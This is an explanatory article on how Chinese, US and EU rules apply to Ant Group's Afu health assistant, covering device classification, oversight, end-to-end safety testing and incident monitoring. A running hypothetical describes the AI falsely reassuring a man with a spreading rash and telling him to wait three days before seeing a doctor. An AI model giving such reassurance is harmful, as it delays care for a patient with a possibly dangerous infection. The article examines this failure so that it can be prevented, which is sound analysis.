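Chinese health authorities don't allow first consultations or definitive diagnoses online, according to a translator's note in Toyo Keizai's article. China's 2022 rules on internet medical care also forbid AI software from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment, and from generating prescriptions automatically. If a doctor finds that an online patient has a new problem, the doctor must end the consultation and direct the patient to a physical hospital.

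These rules allow an app to give general health information. Afu could tell the man that a sore, growing rash with fever needs an examination today. Telling him "It looks like an insect bite, so use this cream" would be much closer to diagnosis and treatment, even without a prescription.

Ant's descriptions of the app have varied. In December 2025, it renamed the app and moved away from presenting it as a diagnostic tool (Wang, *The ethics of Ant Afu*, 2026). The next month, Ant said that Afu does not provide medical diagnoses or replace doctors (Sing Tao Headline, *蚂蚁阿福推出半年月活跃用户3000万*, 2026). But at the November launch, Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, said that tools such as Afu provide people with health consultations and "diagnosis and treatment advice" as professional as a top hospital's (IT之家, *蚂蚁 CEO 韩歆毅：阿福已有 1.5 亿用户成全球最大 AI 健康应用*, 2026).

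The app's behaviour matters more than either description. In one user's case, Afu identified dermatitis caused by an insect bite and suggested medication. The dermatologist who tested the photo feature looked at the case and agreed with the result, which is hard to distinguish from a diagnosis.

Bringing in a doctor doesn't fully solve the legal problem. The man's rash is new, so under the 2022 rules the doctor should send him to a hospital instead of treating him online. The referral would still help him a great deal, because he mainly needs someone to recognise the urgency. If nobody does, it is unclear who is responsible. UDN describes liability among doctors, hospitals and platforms as a grey area when AI-assisted diagnosis goes wrong.

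### The United States: four conditions for avoiding device rules

Ant has announced an international version of Afu but has not named the countries or confirmed that it will include video calls. If Ant offered the calls in the United States, the central issue would be whether the software is a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that supports medical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

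1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The rash call fails the first condition because the FDA counts any picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. Naming several possible causes instead of one would not help, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that lists possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image. They also include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough, so Afu's listening feature could raise the same issue.

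The call does not meet the third condition because the man is a patient. The FDA says software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

The fourth condition concerns time. The FDA believes that a professional who has to act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, and that urgency increases automation bias. Under the guidance, for example, some software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid device oversight, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

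The FDA has not defined where "time-critical" begins, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The distinction is especially hard to apply to an assistant that answers any health question, because the assistant can't tell whether a problem is urgent until it has asked the right questions. For example, a rash that has grown since breakfast may be urgent, while one that has itched for three months isn't.

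Removing the camera would not make Afu exempt, because it would still advise patients. But under its policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, such as a symptom checklist that suggests possible conditions and when to see a doctor. It might therefore not enforce them for a simple questionnaire about the rash, but it probably would for a video call that analyses it.

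According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, which composes new text or speech. The agency has included some generative AI devices in a pilot programme that lets them reach patients without the usual authorisation.

### How the FDA might judge a conversation

On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

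The paper suggests judging risk by how strongly the software directs or takes an action and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts displaying a risk score for heart problems with directing a patient to seek emergency care. The second is more directive and so carries more risk.

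Reassurance fits poorly into this scheme. "It looks like an insect bite" sounds like mere information, yet it could lead the man with the rash to stay at home with a serious infection. "Go to the emergency department now" is a strong direction, but if it is wrong, he loses an evening. A regulator should therefore also consider what the patient is likely to do after hearing the answer, including the possibility that he does nothing.

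The FDA is considering some of these problems. It wants to assess risk over whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can turn into advice to act, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer to a patient any less directive. In the rash call, the AI did tell the man to see a doctor, but it told him to wait three days first, which made its advice more dangerous.

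Developers could test a system in several ways before it affects anyone's care. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists some that the FDA is exploring, such as running the software on past cases or letting it operate without showing its output. Ant could use the second method on video calls between patients and human doctors. The AI would process each call and record what it would have advised, and researchers would compare this with the doctor's advice and with what later happened to the patient. But the doctor would choose the questions, so this test could not show whether the AI would have asked about fever.

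### The European Union: device checks and human oversight

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and the maker's promotional statements help determine that intent. A remark like Han's about diagnosis and treatment advice could therefore weaken a claim that the app only provides information.

Software that informs such decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Cellulitis can become life-threatening, so a system that decides whether the man's rash can wait could belong in one of the higher classes. In all three classes, an independent body must assess the device before its maker can sell it.

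That independent assessment also makes an AI device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Having a doctor join only on request would be weak oversight, because no doctor is present during the rash call unless the man asks for one. Oversight would be stronger if a doctor joined automatically whenever a user reported a growing rash, however confident the AI was.

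The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2, 2028. The Medical Device Regulation already applies.

### Testing from what the patient says to what the patient does

None of these rules sets out how to test an entire spoken consultation. In October 2026 Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposed a framework for this. It covers everything from the patient's words to the patient's actions, in six areas. It was written for voice systems, but the rash call could fail in any of them:

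| Area in Hussein's framework | How the rash call could fail |
|---|---|
| Recognising medically important speech | The man mentions shivering, but the software mishears the word |
| Preserving the intended meaning | "It has spread since this morning" becomes "it appeared this morning" |
| Fitting the advice to local care | The AI sends him to a clinic that is closed in the evening |
| Recognising risk and reaching a person who can help | The AI doesn't ask about fever, or no doctor is available |
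| Making sure the patient understands and can act | He takes "keep an eye on it" to mean that it isn't serious |
| Governance of the whole service | The company updates the model without repeating the safety tests |

For a video call, testers would need to add whether the AI sees the rash correctly.

If each of the first five stages works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole exchange works only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A test that covers only the AI's reasoning would miss most of these failures. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper about the patient-calling system Polaris, reports that many apparent reasoning errors begin earlier, in areas such as speech recognition.

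Under Hussein's proposal, developers first define the system's intended use, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. Developers then collect evidence in each area and apply "non-compensatory" safety gates, meaning a good result in one area can't make up for a dangerous failure in another. Suppose a system scores 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% in four areas but recognises only 70% of emergencies. Its average is 92%, but it would fail a gate that required it to recognise 95% of emergencies.

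Hussein illustrates this with a hypothetical service that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after an operation. The service does well on average but misses a red flag, and that failure alone can block its release.

The framework is untested, as Hussein states. Nobody has shown that developers can apply it in practice or that it improves patients' health. It also sets no universal numerical thresholds.

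Its results would depend heavily on the number of test cases. A system that makes a critical error in 1% of relevant cases has a 37% chance of making none in 100 tests. A developer could therefore pass more easily by testing less, unless the rules set a minimum number of dangerous cases. With enough tests, almost any system or doctor will make a critical error.

Blocking a release can also do harm. Toyo Keizai reports that more than half of Afu's users live in smaller cities, which have fewer major hospitals. Without Afu, some might not ask anyone about a rash. An imperfect assistant could still get more of them to a doctor in time, but it could also delay care by falsely reassuring them.

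Even so, strict pre-release testing makes sense for failures that developers can foresee and easily prevent. For example, they could require the AI to ask about fever whenever someone reports a spreading rash, and to recommend same-day care if the person has a fever. Developers should not release a system that fails such a test until they have fixed the problem, which need not take long.

Dora, a voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery, is due to take part in a multilingual trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. To prepare a Turkish version, researchers played a recorded call to seven Turkish-speaking adults and asked for their views, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. A group this small can point out confusing wording but cannot show how often the system would miss a warning sign.

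### Finding harm after release

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for close monitoring afterwards, as Covington explains in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This would work only if the company can find out when its advice has harmed someone.

Makers of medical devices already have to report serious incidents to the authorities:

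| Where | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20 days for a serious injury | 7 days for a death |
| United States | 30 days for a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| European Union | 15 days for a serious incident | 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health |

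These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, which may never happen in the rash example. The man goes to hospital two days later with a severe infection. The doctors treat his leg but don't know about the video call, and he may blame himself for waiting. To Ant, the call looks like a success, because he thanked the AI and didn't ask for a doctor.

Doctors reviewing a random sample of calls would find few such cases. Suppose an app handles a million video calls a day and gives dangerous reassurance in 100 of them, or one in 10,000. Doctors who reviewed 1,000 random calls a day would find one of these about every ten days.

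Reviewers would find many more dangerous errors by concentrating on calls that mention warning signs. If 2% of calls mention something like a spreading rash, and these calls contain 80% of the dangerous errors, then one in 250 of them contains a dangerous error. By reviewing 1,000 of these calls a day, they would find about four errors, 40 times as many as in 1,000 random calls. They should still check some random calls, because the other 20% of dangerous errors would be in calls that mention no warning sign.

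A follow-up message could catch the mistake while there is still time to treat the infection. Afu already sends users reminders about sleep, diet and exercise. It could ask the man to draw a line around the rash, then message him a few hours later to check whether the redness has crossed it. If it has, or if he doesn't reply, a doctor could call him. Follow-ups like this would also give Ant a record of what happened after calls with Afu, which it could use to calculate the error rate it has not published.

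Monitoring has to continue for as long as the service runs, because the underlying model may change. Many developers build on another company's model, and Covington reports that the FDA is asking how they should detect and respond to updates to that model. A new version might recognise rashes better but ask fewer questions about fever, so developers should repeat the critical tests before each update reaches patients.
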